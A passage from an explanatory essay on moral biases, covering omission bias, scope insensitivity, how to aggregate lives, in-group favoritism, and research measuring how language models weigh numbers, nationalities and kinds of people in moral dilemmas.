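1. In the first version, the friend will act only on her instruction. If she says yes, she has had the deer killed, which she believes is wrong. She answers "no", although she thinks the deer will be worse off.
2. In the second version, the friend has decided for himself. She believes that she must not kill, but not that she must prevent every killing by others. She also thinks that stopping him would be worse for the deer. She answers "no" again.
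3. If someone asks her which outcome is better, she says in both versions that it is better for the deer to die.

Her principle and her view of the outcomes stay the same throughout. The test classifies her as biased because it treats her answers as preferences between outcomes, although she also cares about what she herself does.

The defense is less convincing if she thinks the deer should live. A rule that permits her to allow a death does not require her to allow it, and she could prevent this one with a word. She would then need another reason for her second "no", such as respect for her friend's decision.

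Her first "no" is also weaker because she hit the deer. Someone who causes an injury usually has a stronger duty to relieve the suffering than a passer-by does, so she cannot easily say that she is merely allowing the suffering. And if killing the deer is a kindness, a rule against doing harm would not forbid it, so she needs a rule against killing.

In another of Lee and colleagues' examples, the preference for inaction is harder to defend on principle. A model advises going ahead with an operation that is already scheduled, but advises against arranging the same operation for the same patient if none is scheduled. The operation is for the patient's own benefit, so a rule against harming some people to help others does not apply. The answers might still be reasonable if the schedule showed that a well-informed doctor had recommended the operation, but a fair test would rule out that explanation.

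### Telling principle from reluctance

We can't tell from two "no" answers alone whether a judge is following a principle or is merely reluctant to act. The simplest extra check is to ask which outcome is better in each version. If the driver says the deer should die in one version and live in the other, her view of the outcomes depends on what happens by default, which her principle does not explain.

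Researchers could also make the act trivial. Suppose a friend will switch off a lamp only if you say so, or will switch it off unless you object. Nobody suffers either way, so a principle about harm gives no reason to answer "no" both when asked whether to say so and when asked whether to object. A judge who does this across many pairs is probably either reluctant to intervene or inclined to answer "no" to any question. Rewording the questions so that "yes" means leaving things alone would distinguish these explanations.

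Another variation makes the judge responsible for the danger or gives her a role such as lifeguard. Someone who follows the principle should then be much less willing to stand by, while someone who simply dislikes acting may not change. Ritov and Baron mention earlier research in which people in positions of responsibility preferred harmful acts to harmful omissions. The 2022 meta-analysis found signs that role responsibility affects omission bias, but it included too few studies to be conclusive.

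Experiments suggest that people are influenced by both principle and reluctance. Many more students accepted the vaccine when it killed only children who would have died anyway, as expected if they objected to killing children who would otherwise have lived. In another experiment by Spranca and his colleagues, a soldier avoids a difficult mission by failing to receive a radio message. He either leaves an antenna pointing the wrong way or fails to step aside when his body is blocking it. He stays still in both versions, but 14 of 27 people thought it worse to block the antenna, and none thought it better. A defender of the doing-allowing distinction can say that the soldier who blocks the antenna is himself the obstacle, which is closer to doing harm.

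But students were about as reluctant to vaccinate their own child as to support a compulsory program. The principle gives a parent much less reason to refuse a vaccine for their own child, who is at risk from both the disease and the vaccine, than to oppose a program that kills some children to save others. Principles about harming others also can't easily explain why people were reluctant when they imagined themselves as patients.

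Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, define cognitive bias in language models as systematic departure from correct answers that researchers can compute. The patient's choice fits this definition if she wants only to avoid brain damage, because she chose a 20% risk of it over a 15% risk. The driver's choice does not fit, because no calculation shows whether having the deer killed is morally permissible.

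## Whether moral judgment should scale with the number of lives

It can seem obvious that saving 100 people is worth more than saving 36. But people often respond to large numbers of victims much as they respond to small ones. Whether this scope insensitivity is an error depends on which of these claims is true:

- **More is better.** If nothing else differs, an outcome in which more people survive is better.
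- **Value is proportional.** Saving twice as many people is worth exactly twice as much.
- **Numbers settle what to do.** The right choice is the one that saves the most people.

One can think that saving more lives is better without thinking that value is proportional to the number saved, for example if the thousandth life adds something but less than the first. Someone who refuses to push a stranger off the footbridge to save five others may even think that five deaths are exactly five times as bad as one, but she denies that the number of deaths alone determines what to do.

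### Paying for birds

The best-known evidence comes from a survey about protecting birds. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons of oil in 1989, Exxon hired the economists Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues to study contingent valuation, which prices environmental damage by asking people what they would pay to prevent it. For *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (1992), they asked shoppers at two malls in and around Atlanta how much their households would agree to pay every year, through higher prices, for nets over ponds of waste oil.

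Some shoppers read that the nets would save about 2,000 migratory waterfowl a year, others 20,000, and others 200,000. On average, they said they would pay $80, $78 and $88 respectively, and the median was $25 in every group. Each group gave fewer than 300 usable answers, and the economists calculated that samples at least twice as large might have made the slightly higher average for 200,000 birds statistically significant. Even then, paying a tenth more to save a hundred times as many birds would be far from proportional.

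These sums are a poor measure of moral value. If a household would pay $80 a year to save 2,000 birds, a proportional answer for 200,000 would be $8,000 a year, which most households could not spare. In early trials of the survey, many people estimated what the nets would cost instead of what the birds were worth to them, and covering a pond costs the same however many birds land on it. Desvousges and colleagues changed the wording to prevent this, but some shoppers may still have estimated the cost. The economist Michael Hanemann also objected that the survey described the birds as a share of the whole population, from "much less than 1%" to "about 2%", which made the three numbers look alike.

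Asking what people would pay also assumes that they have to buy the birds' safety. *Contingent Valuation*, a review of the method, explains that the right question depends on who holds the property right. If people are already entitled to something, researchers should ask how much compensation they would accept for losing it. The economists excluded 95 shoppers who answered $0 in protest, for instance because they thought their household should not have to pay. Desvousges and colleagues took the result as evidence against the survey method, not against the shoppers' morals.

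### The same lives in a larger disaster

Experiments that ask about human lives, without asking people for their own money, avoid some of these problems. Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1997), in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, asked 162 students whether a small country should send a water-purification plane to Rwandan refugees. The plane would keep about 1,500 sick people alive each day wherever it went. On a scale from 0 to 8, the students rated its benefit at 6.46 in camps of 11,000 people and 4.54 in camps of 250,000. They would send it to the small camps 93% of the time and to the large ones 59% of the time. (These figures leave out the 17% of students who thought the plane would save substantially more people in a small camp.)

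In another of their experiments, 54 students considered programs that would each save 4,500 refugees from cholera, one in a large camp and one in a smaller camp. Nearly all agreed that the number saved would be the same, yet 44% then said it was better to save them in the smaller camp. Few mentioned the practical concerns that could justify this preference, such as that scarce clean water might start a riot in a large camp or that disease might return there. One student mentioned riots and seven mentioned infection, but several of those seven used it to argue for the larger camp.

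Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues call the pattern psychophysical numbing because it resembles how people perceive light. In some studies, a lamp four times as intense as another looks only twice as bright. Similarly, saving 1,500 people seems to matter less when they are out of 250,000 than when they are out of a smaller group.

The effect depends heavily on how researchers ask the question. In a third experiment, 165 students imagined running a foundation and said how many lives a treatment would have to save each year to deserve $10 million. When the disease killed more people, 65% set a higher minimum. Their median minimum was 9,000 lives for a disease that killed 15,000 people a year and 100,000 for one that killed 290,000. The same students then compared three treatments side by side, which would save 10,000 of 15,000 people, 15,000 of 160,000, and 20,000 of 290,000. Over 60% ranked the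 treatments by the number of lives saved, and about 16% ranked them by the proportion saved.

Many students therefore used a different standard once they could compare the numbers directly. This comes close to reflective disavowal, but nobody showed them the conflict or asked whether they wanted to change their earlier answers.

Paul Slovic, one of the researchers, has since applied the idea to mass killing. In *Psychic Numbing and Genocide*, Slovic (2006) asks why people who would go to great lengths to rescue one person become indifferent when that person is one of many. In *Psychic Numbing and Mass Atrocity*, Slovic, Zionts and colleagues (2013) conclude that we cannot rely on feeling alone and need laws and institutions based on reasoned analysis of our obligations.

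*Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* reports that compassion sometimes falls as the number of victims grows, instead of just leveling off. A fall would be a more serious fault because it conflicts with the claim that saving more lives is better, whereas a response that rises ever more slowly is compatible with it.

Numbing may also have a cause unrelated to feeling. Researchers writing for the British Academy propose that people judge a death toll by comparing it with others they have come across. Most deadly events kill few people, so the difference between 5 deaths and 50 stands out more than the difference between 5,005 and 5,050. Their model predicts that sensitivity to death tolls will vary between countries, depending on the disasters people there are used to. If they are right, people's reactions partly depend on how unusual a disaster is, which is a poor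 guide to how bad it is for the victims.

### When 36 lives outweigh 100

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky built diminishing sensitivity into prospect theory, their account of how people choose under uncertainty. The square root is a simple curve with this property. If saving a group of $N$ people has the value

$$v(N) = \sqrt{N}$$

then saving one group of 100 is worth 10. Saving a group of 9 is worth 3, so saving four such groups, valued separately, is worth 12. On this scale, saving 36 people beats saving 100.

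The result depends on how someone has divided the people up. If $N$ people form $k$ equal groups, their total value is

$$k\sqrt{N/k} = \sqrt{kN}$$

Valued as a single group, the 36 are worth 6 and rank below the 100. If the 100 also form four groups, they are worth 20 and again rank above the 36. An official could reverse the ranking by redrawing boundaries on a map of a refugee camp, without changing anything for the people inside it.

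Defenders of linear scaling consider it an error for the value of saving people to depend on how they are grouped. If grouping makes no difference, value must be proportional to the number of people saved. Any group of $N$ people can be divided into $N$ groups of one, so the value of saving them, $v(N)$, must equal $N \times v(1)$.

Someone who prefers a curve could apply it once, to the total number of people, rather than to separate groups. Saving 100 people would then always count for more than saving 36, but she has to say which total she means. If it is the total for each disaster, someone has to decide where one disaster ends and another begins, so the result again depends on how people are grouped. If it is everyone alive, the curve is almost straight over any single rescue. Adding 100 people to eight billion raises the square root about 2.8 times as much as adding 36 does, which is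 almost exactly the ratio of 100 to 36. So even she should treat the value of an ordinary rescue as proportional to the number of lives saved.

The same curve reproduces the framing effect in the disease problem. Saving 200 people for certain is worth about 14.1, while a one-in-three chance of saving 600 is worth about 8.2, so the certain option looks better. When the options are described in terms of deaths, 400 certain deaths count as a loss of 20 and a two-in-three chance of 600 deaths counts as a loss of about 16.3, so the gamble looks better.

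### Whether the numbers should count at all

These arguments assume that lives add up in some way. In *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), the philosopher John Taurek denied this. He imagined having a drug that could save either David, who needs all of it, or five other people, who need a fifth each. Taurek thought that if David owned the drug, he could save himself without wronging the five, and that someone else who cares about David may therefore put David's life first too. Each of the five would lose his own life, as David would, but nobody would suffer a loss five times as great. Taurek concluded that five deaths are not in themselves worse than one. If he had no special reason to favor anyone, he would toss a coin to give each of the six an equal chance.

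Derek Parfit replied to Taurek in *Innumerate Ethics* (1978) that being allowed to favor oneself does not show that the two outcomes are equally bad. For example, a woman may be allowed to save her own arm instead of a stranger's life, but a bystander who could save one or the other should save the life. Parfit thought that equal concern for people leads naturally to counting them: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more." But Taurek could accept that each counts for one and take this to mean that each deserves an equal chance.

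Frances Kamm, in *Morality, Mortality* (1993), and T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), tried to justify saving the larger number without adding people's losses together. The argument runs as follows:

1. Ann is on one island and Bill on another, and a rescuer has time to reach only one of them. Their claims are equal, so there is a tie.
2. Carol then turns up on Bill's island.
3. If the rescuer still tosses a coin, Carol's presence has made no difference to what he does. She can object that he is treating her as if she were not there.
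4. So her claim should break the tie, and the rescuer should go to Bill and Carol.

Michael Otsuka objected in 2000 that this does combine claims. Ann's claim is as strong as Carol's, so Carol's can tip the balance only when taken together with Bill's. Kamm has another argument that is harder to resist. It is worse if Bill and Carol die than if only Bill does, and Bill's death is exactly as bad as Ann's, so the deaths of Bill and Carol are worse than Ann's. To defend a coin toss, Taurek would have to deny that deaths can be better or worse from a neutral point of view, which is a lot to give up.

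Tie-breaking arguments support saving 100 people over 36, because matching each of the 36 with one of the 100 leaves 64 people unmatched. But they do not show that value is proportional to the number of lives saved, so they cannot settle a choice between saving 100 people for certain and a 50% chance of saving 300. If value is proportional, the gamble is better, because it saves 150 people on average. If value grows with the square root of the number saved, the certain rescue is better, with a value of 10 against an expected value of about 8.7 for the gamble.

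Jens Timmermann (2004) proposed a middle position between tossing a coin and always saving the larger group. In his lottery, each person has an equal chance of being picked, and the rescuer saves that person's group. A larger group would then have a better chance of rescue, about 74% for the group of 100 against the group of 36.

### Small harms and large numbers

Counting equal harms is less controversial than adding up small harms to outweigh a large one. In an example of Scanlon's, Jones is trapped in a television station and suffering painful electric shocks. Rescuing him now would interrupt a football match that millions of people are watching. Most readers think no number of viewers could justify leaving him there until the match ends. But if each viewer's annoyance counts for something and these annoyances add up, the total annoyance of a large enough audience must outweigh Jones's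 pain.

In *How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?* (2014), Alex Voorhoeve defends a limited form of aggregation, in which we add up only claims that are strong enough, compared with the strongest claim on the other side, to be relevant. On his test, a claim is relevant if the person facing the smaller harm could permissibly avoid it instead of saving a stranger from the larger one. Enough cases of paralysis can therefore outweigh a death, since a person may refuse to become paralyzed to save a stranger's life, but no number of headaches can, since a person may not refuse to endure a headache for the same purpose.

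This fits many people's judgments, but its two-way comparisons do not produce a single ranking. Enough cases of paralysis outweigh one death, enough lost hands may outweigh those cases of paralysis, and so on through smaller harms down to headaches, yet no number of headaches outweighs the death. Voorhoeve accepts this result because he thinks that what we should do can depend on which options are available. Anyone who thinks that "better than" must form a consistent ranking has a strong reason to reject his view.

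Michael Huemer goes further in questioning the intuitions behind limited aggregation. In *In Defence of Repugnance* (2008), he defends the claim that a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a smaller population of very happy people. Most people find this hard to believe, but Huemer argues that we should give such reactions little weight because we cannot grasp large numbers. We imagine a billion years of some pleasure in almost the same way as a million years, though the first is a thousand times longer.

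The experiments on numbing give Huemer's argument some support, since people in them responded weakly to differences far smaller than the ones Huemer discusses. His argument is a good reason to distrust our sense of how bad a billion headaches would be in total. But Voorhoeve's position does not depend on imagining large numbers. He holds that no single person with a headache has a claim that can compete with someone's life, and we can easily consider one headache and one life. Huemer's argument is also about which outcomes are better, so even if he is right, it does not follow that we should decide what to do by the numbers.

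### What language models do with numbers

Some Moral Machine scenarios offer a choice between a larger and a smaller group. In *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2025) measured how group size and the other factors affected the choices of 52 models. As in the original experiment, a weight of 0.6 for group size means the larger group's chance of being spared was 60 percentage points higher. A negative weight means the model spared the smaller group more often.

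| Judge | Weight on number of lives |
|---|---|
| People | 0.6 or 0.7 (the paper gives both) |
| o1-mini | about 1.0 |
| GPT-4 versions | above 0.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | above 0.8 |
| Most GPT-4o versions | 0.7 |
| Gemini versions | 0.4 to 0.8 |
| PaLM 2 and Llama 3.1 8B | −0.3 |
| Gemma 2 (2B and 9B) | −0.4 |

bin Ahmad and Takemoto describe the heavier weights as a utilitarian bias stronger than people's. But the human figure pools the choices of a great many people. A weight of 0.6 means that about 80% of choices favored the larger group, which is what one would see if four people in five always favored it and the fifth never did. A model with a weight of 0.9 may therefore be no more extreme than a typical person.

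The test also only compares sparing more lives with sparing fewer, so a model that always spares the larger group gets a weight of 1 whether it treats five lives as worth five times as much as one or only slightly more.

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, varied the numbers more systematically. They gave six models that can read text and images dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others, at seven ratios from one saved for every ten sacrificed to ten saved for every one. The models received each dilemma as text, as an image containing the text, or as their own written description of that image.

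With text, most models acted more often as the ratio of lives saved to lives sacrificed improved. For example, Llama 3.2 90B acted about 10% of the time at the worst ratio and 60% at the best. With images, its rate stayed between 30% and 35% at every ratio. LLaVA 34B, an older research model, rarely acted with text and nearly always acted with images, even when that meant sacrificing ten people to save one. Gemini 2.5 Flash was more consistent.

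The models could read the text in the images almost perfectly, and written descriptions mostly produced the same pattern as the original text, so the image itself seems to have caused the change. Yang and colleagues compare the change to fast, intuitive thinking in people, though they did not test this explanation directly. Giving the same answer at every ratio is not always a fault, because someone who believes it is always wrong to kill one person to save others will always refuse. But no moral view implies that the ratio should matter only when the case is presented in text.

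*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (Marks and Vollberg, 2026) describes a third experiment, which used money rather than lives. Marks and Vollberg asked models to rate how it would feel to win or lose between £0.20 and £12, then fitted a curve in which the rating grows with the amount raised to some power. A power of 1 means that ratings are proportional to the amount, and 0.5 means that they are proportional to its square root. When nine chat models rated each amount separately, the power was between 0.01 and 0.37. Even at 0.37, ten times as much money produces a rating only about 2.3 times as strong. When two of the models rated all the amounts together, the power rose to between 0.87 and 0.98.

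This resembles how the students ranked treatments by lives saved once they saw them side by side. It is not evidence about how models value lives. The reason usually given for valuing extra money less is that a person's second thousand pounds buys less important things than the first. That reason does not apply to lives, because the second person saved has as much to lose as the first. Marks and Vollberg also found that most models' choices between gambles largely followed the average payoff, so a model's ratings may be a poor guide to its choices.

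### Which departures count as improvements

If a model's judgments about numbers of lives differ from people's, whether its judgments are better depends on one's view of aggregation. In the table, "full aggregation" means adding up all harms, however small.

| What the model does | Taurek | Tie-breaking | Limited aggregation | Full aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives 1,500 lives the same value in a small camp and a large one | Better | Better | Better | Better |
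| Always saves the larger group when nothing else differs | Not better | Better | Better | Better |
| Values lives in exact proportion to their number | Not better | No verdict | Better | Better |
| Lets enough headaches outweigh a life | Worse | Worse | Worse | Better |

If the camps differ only in size, as assumed in the table, all four views support ignoring the number of people the plane cannot reach, because those people are no better or worse off whichever 1,500 it saves. Someone might still prefer the small camp because helping a large share of its people could keep a community together, but they would have to show that the community was at risk of breaking up.

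The two studies about lives did not test this, because neither held the number saved constant while changing the number at risk. Bin Ahmad and Takemoto varied the size of the groups, and Yang and colleagues varied the ratio of people saved to people sacrificed. Researchers could test it by presenting the refugee camps to a model in separate conversations, then dividing the same refugees into one camp or four. They would also have to keep the victims' nationality fixed, in case a model values lives differently by country.

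## Whether favoring one's own group is a bias

Counting lives equally requires ignoring whose lives they are, but people often favor members of their own group, even when membership means almost nothing. Philosophers have argued for more than two thousand years about when this is wrong.

### Groups that mean almost nothing

The psychologist Henri Tajfel and his colleagues (1971) told teenage boys at a school in Bristol that they had been grouped by, for example, whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky, but had actually assigned them at random. Each boy divided points, worth small sums of money, between pairs of other boys, knowing only their groups and code numbers. Most gave more to their own group. On one answer sheet, the choices ran from 7 points for an insider and 1 for an outsider, through 13 each, to 19 for the insider and 25 for the outsider. The last option gave a boy's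 own group the most points, but many boys gave up points to keep their group ahead.

Daniel Balliet, Junhui Wu and Carsten De Dreu (2014) pooled 212 results from experiments on cooperation. People cooperated about 0.32 standard deviations more with members of their own group than with outsiders. If cooperation follows a bell curve, a random person dealing with a member of their own group is more cooperative than a random person dealing with an outsider about 59% of the time.

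People also approve of helping their group. Oliver Scott Curry and his colleagues (2019) searched ethnographic records of 60 societies for moral judgments about seven kinds of cooperation, including helping one's group, and found that nearly all the judgments were favorable. But a rule to help one's group doesn't settle how much less outsiders should get, and a moral view shared by every society could still be mistaken.

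Bilancini, Boncinelli and colleagues (2020), in *"Do the Right Thing" for Whom?*, tested whether people favor their group less when they think about morality. They grouped 502 Americans by their answers to five questions, then asked each to split 100 points between an insider, who had mostly given the same answers, and an outsider. Outsiders got an average of 42.5 points when the questions had nothing to do with morality and 37.7 when they were about moral issues. These averages combine two rounds. The researchers told everyone before the second round to do what they thought was morally right, and the outsiders' average rose from 37.5 points to 42.8.

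This suggests that people regard some of their favoritism as wrong, though some participants favored their group more after the reminder. The reminder always came in the second round, so repetition may explain part of the change. Even after the reminder, participants on average gave more to members of their own group.

### The case for impartial concern

In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), Singer argued that natural selection made people care about their relatives and about others who might return a favor, and that reasoning extends this concern to more people. To justify themselves to the rest of their tribe, people have to give reasons that do not depend on whose interests are at stake, and those reasons apply equally to people outside the tribe.

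This argument is strong against someone who claims that his own group simply matters more, but weaker against someone who says that all parents may put their own children first. That rule doesn't depend on who holds it, since it gives every parent the same permission.

Impartialists can often accept her behavior anyway. Children usually do better when particular adults are responsible for them, so a rule that parents should look after their own may be best for everyone. The philosopher Robert Goodin made a similar argument about countries in *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?* (1988). On his view, states divide up duties that people owe to everyone, much as a hospital assigns each patient to a doctor. Someone without an effective state, such as a refugee, therefore has a claim on all the other states.

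Narrow concern may also be a way of coping with limited attention. In *Bounded Morality*, Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026) describe a trade-off between how many people or groups a judge considers and how thoroughly it reasons about them. A judge with more capacity could do more of both, so they recommend designing machines whose moral reasoning expands with their capacity, rather than machines that copy human judgments. This approach would help with outsiders whom people overlook. But limited attention does not explain why Tajfel's boys favored their own group, since they saw both recipients listed on the same sheet.

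### The case for partiality

Bernard Williams thought that some partiality needs no impartial justification. In *Persons, Character and Morality* (1976), he discusses a man who can save either his wife or another person from danger, but not both. Williams says the man has had "one thought too many" if his reason for saving her is that she is his wife and that morality permits saving one's wife in such situations.

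Samuel Scheffler argued for this view in *Relationships and Responsibilities* (1997). He held that valuing a friendship for its own sake partly means seeing it as a reason to do things for the friend that one need not do for others. Niko Kolodny argued in *Love as Valuing a Relationship* (2003) that love responds to a relationship and its history, which explains why a mother can put her son first without believing he is better than other children.

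Scheffler also took seriously an objection on behalf of outsiders. Friends already benefit from their friendship, and special duties between them give them a further advantage over people who may have no friends at all. The objection is most serious when the insiders are rich and the outsiders poor.

The same dispute divided two schools of ancient Chinese philosophy. The Mohists, followers of Mozi, defended impartial care. In one of their arguments, a man leaving on a dangerous journey has to entrust his family either to a friend who cares for other people's families as for his own or to a friend who does not. They said that anyone would choose the first, even someone who rejects impartial care in theory. But the man's motive is partial, because he wants his own family looked after, and a third friend with a special loyalty to him might be a better choice still.

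The Confucian philosopher Mencius defended graded concern, which is strongest for one's parents and weaker for more distant people. He asked whether a Mohist really believed that people love a neighbor's baby as much as their brother's child. He also thought that anyone who saw a child about to fall into a well would feel alarm, whoever its parents were. His view therefore allows people to do more for their families, but not to ignore strangers.

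### Role, relationship and category

Both sides still condemn a judge who gives a stranger a lighter sentence because they belong to the same ethnic group. Impartialists object that the defendant's interests count no more than anyone else's. Defenders of partiality can add that the judge and the defendant share an ethnicity but no history, so there is no relationship for her to value.

Suppose the defendant is the judge's daughter. They have a real relationship, but the judge's role requires her to treat all defendants alike, so she should hand the case to someone else. Similarly, a doctor may spend his savings on treatment for his son but may not move him up the kidney waiting list. A role can also require partiality, as when a lawyer argues for her own client. Whether favoritism is a bias therefore depends on the person's role and on whether anything besides a shared label connects her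 to the person she favors.

Fellow citizens are harder to classify. Most of them are strangers to each other, but they pay for the same institutions and live under laws they make together. That is a good reason to reserve a state pension for those who paid into it, but a much weaker reason to rescue a drowning compatriot before a drowning foreigner. In public arguments about national loyalty, people often fail to distinguish these two kinds of case.

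### Exchange rates between lives

A language model has no family or country of its own, so when it prefers to save people of one nationality, it cannot be valuing a relationship with them. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for such preferences as follows:

1. They repeatedly gave a model two outcomes, such as saving certain numbers of people in two countries, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They also reversed the order of the options.
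2. From the model's choices, they estimated a score for each outcome, called its utility. The model tends to choose outcomes with higher utilities.
3. For each country, they fitted a curve to the utility of saving $N$ people, $U(N) = a\ln N + b$.
4. They used the curves to work out how many lives in one country have the same utility as one life in another.

For GPT-4o, about ten American lives had the same utility as one Japanese life, and about ten Christian lives the same as one atheist life. According to *frontier llm race sex exchange rates*, a forum post summarizing the results, Nigerians ranked first and Americans last, with a ratio of roughly 20 to 1 between them.

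These ratios partly depend on how strongly the model responds to numbers. Since $\ln 1 = 0$, $b$ is the utility of saving one person. The number of American lives that match one Japanese life is therefore

$$N = \exp\left(\frac{b_{\text{Japan}} - b_{\text{US}}}{a_{\text{US}}}\right)$$

Suppose the difference between the two values of $b$ is 1. If $a_{\text{US}}$ is 1, one Japanese life matches about 2.7 American lives. If $a_{\text{US}}$ is 0.25, meaning the model responds less to the number of Americans saved, one Japanese life matches about 55. Nationality has the same effect on the utility of one life in both cases. An extreme exchange rate can therefore come from a modest preference between countries combined with scope insensitivity.

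Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, objected that the original questions did not let the model treat lives as equal. They asked GPT-4o to compare 11 countries on two rating scales. It favored some countries over others on the scale without a neutral option, but chose "No preference" for every pair when the scale included one. Similarly, nearly all the human respondents asked to choose between killing men and killing women chose equal treatment once it was an option.

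This is a good objection to the claim that GPT-4o assigns a fixed value to each nationality, but it doesn't make the forced choices meaningless. Mazeika and colleagues found that models without a preference often gave the same letter every time, which averaging over both orders turns into a tie, so a consistent preference for one country needs another explanation. They also acknowledge that a model may deny such a preference when asked directly. Khan and colleagues averaged ratings and did not calculate exchange rates, so their result doesn't show what the model would do if asked to choose between one Japanese life and five American ones with "No preference" as an option. The neutral answers are probably the better guide for a chatbot that can decline to choose, but the forced choices matter more for a program that has to send the only ambulance somewhere.

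The context of a question can also affect the answer. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) put similar questions to five models while they were working on tasks such as a news article, a school essay or a Reddit post. They compared each pair of outcomes across five contexts, including a neutral one with no task. For the median pair, the largest exchange rate was 2.47 times the smallest, but this figure covers money, animals and other outcomes as well as lives.

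The models also ranked 14 outcomes involving lives, which were preventing one death and adding one year of life in each of seven regions. Trhlik and colleagues measured how similar each model's rankings were across contexts, on a scale where 1 means identical. A model that always ranked preventing a death above adding a year, but ordered the regions at random, would score about 0.75 on average. In the two contexts that differed most, Qwen3 30B scored 0.42 and Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.59, so their rankings of regions were unstable. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.96, so its ranking hardly depended on the context.

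The models in *Utility Engineering*, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok 2, are now old. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) applied the same kind of test to seven newer models, among them GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2. On average, the fitted utilities predicted 93% of held-out choices about countries. So the newer models also rank countries consistently, but this figure does not show which countries they favor or by how much. The forum post quotes a blogger who tested newer models for differences by race and sex and found only Grok 4 Fast roughly egalitarian. That blog post is weak evidence because it is unreviewed, and the objection about forced choices may also apply to it.

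### Nine models and 50,400 dilemmas

Xu, Yan and Zhu (2025), in *Bias in Decision-Making for AI's Ethical Dilemmas*, tested nine models for preferences between kinds of people instead of countries. The models chose whom to give a lift on a snowy night, whom to rescue from the sea, whom to throw out of a sinking hot-air balloon and whom to hit with a car whose brakes had failed. The people differed in one or two of seven respects: age, gender, dress, skin color, race, looks and disability. The models gave 50,400 responses in all.

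Overall, the models favored people described as black, disabled, good-looking or modestly dressed. They tended to reject people described as "yellow", unpleasant-looking, non-disabled or luxuriously dressed. But their choices were inconsistent across the two harmful dilemmas. They mostly chose to throw the 70-year-old out of the balloon, but to hit the 8-year-old with the car.

Some of these preferences may be reasonable. A disabled person may be in more danger in the water or have more trouble getting home through snow. Good looks don't affect how much help someone needs, so favoring good-looking people is hard to defend on any view of partiality.

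The preference figures also exclude cases where a model declined to choose. A model that refuses eight times out of ten and picks the black person the other two times scores 100% for that choice, the same as a model that picks the black person all ten times. Xu and colleagues report refusals separately. Refusals were most common for gender, color and race, the categories that people worry about most, so the preference figures for those categories are based on the fewest answers.

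Xu and colleagues also conclude that open-weight models favored marginalized groups more than closed models did. This comparison is less secure, because a positive score means one thing in their definition and the opposite in the caption of the chart that displays it. All nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are now old.

Newer results do not show a general preference for minorities. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) subtracts the rate of decisions against a group from the rate in its favor. In one set of dilemmas, the difference for Muslims was +7.3 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6, +3.5 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and +4.8 for Gemini 3 Flash. For Hispanic people, the differences were −4.1, −15.8 and −3.3, in the same order. Many of the smaller differences are within the margins of error, but DeepSeek's −15.8 for Hispanic people is not.

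### A bias lost or a bias gained

*Utility Engineering* found that GPT-4o, which an American company built, valued American lives least. The model therefore doesn't show the usual favoritism toward compatriots. But if lives count equally, a model that would trade ten American lives for one foreign life is further from equality than an American who would trade two foreign lives for one American life. Similarly, a judge who gives her own ethnic group harsher sentences to prove that she is fair is still treating groups unequally.

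Testing only for the human tendency to favor one's own group can miss the opposite tendency, as with omission bias, so testers should measure unequal treatment in both directions. Defenders of partiality can accept this test when the lives at stake are those of strangers, because the model has no relationship with either group.

Favoring people from poorer countries might also be a response to need. *Need or Reputation?* (2026) had models choose between people with competing requests. The larger models favored requesters from the Global South (the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America), but this preference was weak or absent when both requesters came from countries with equal incomes. Two smaller models favored the Global North, in 85% and 70% of choices, and income had little effect on whom they chose. The larger models therefore seem to have used nationality mainly as a clue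 to need, which is easier to justify than preferring a region for its own sake. Nationality is still a crude clue, since a wealthy Nigerian may need help less than a poor American. Need also can't justify valuing a Nigerian life more highly when everyone in the comparison will die without rescue.

When a model gives advice, it has to consider the relationships of the person asking, such as a woman deciding whether to turn down a job abroad to care for her father. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) compared three recent models' advice on personal dilemmas with survey answers from ten countries. The advice was more individualist than the survey answers overall, with the largest gap for Nigeria, but it was less individualist than the answers from Japan. Advice that puts the woman's own career first is no more impartial than advice that puts her father first, though an impartialist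 may welcome giving less weight to family if she could do more good abroad. A Confucian would say that putting her career first neglects what she owes her father.

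## How far current language models show these biases

The bias-freedom standard makes a practical difference only if models lack the biases that psychologists have documented in people. A model with the same biases as people gains nothing under the standard. If its biases are stronger, both this standard and the human reference standard count against it, because its answers also differ more from people's. The most direct comparison so far found that models showed stronger omission bias than people.

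### More reluctant to act, and more inclined to say "no"

In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 Instruct with people in three studies, and used a fourth to look for the source of the differences. In the first study, 285 people from a representative American sample answered the same 22 questions as the models. Thirteen were moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide. The other nine were collective action problems, which set self-interest against the good of a group, as in deciding whether to save water during a drought.

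In the moral dilemmas, the models endorsed inaction more often than people did. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* that they did so whether or not acting would have broken a moral rule. If so, their answers probably reflected a reluctance to act rather than a principle against doing harm.

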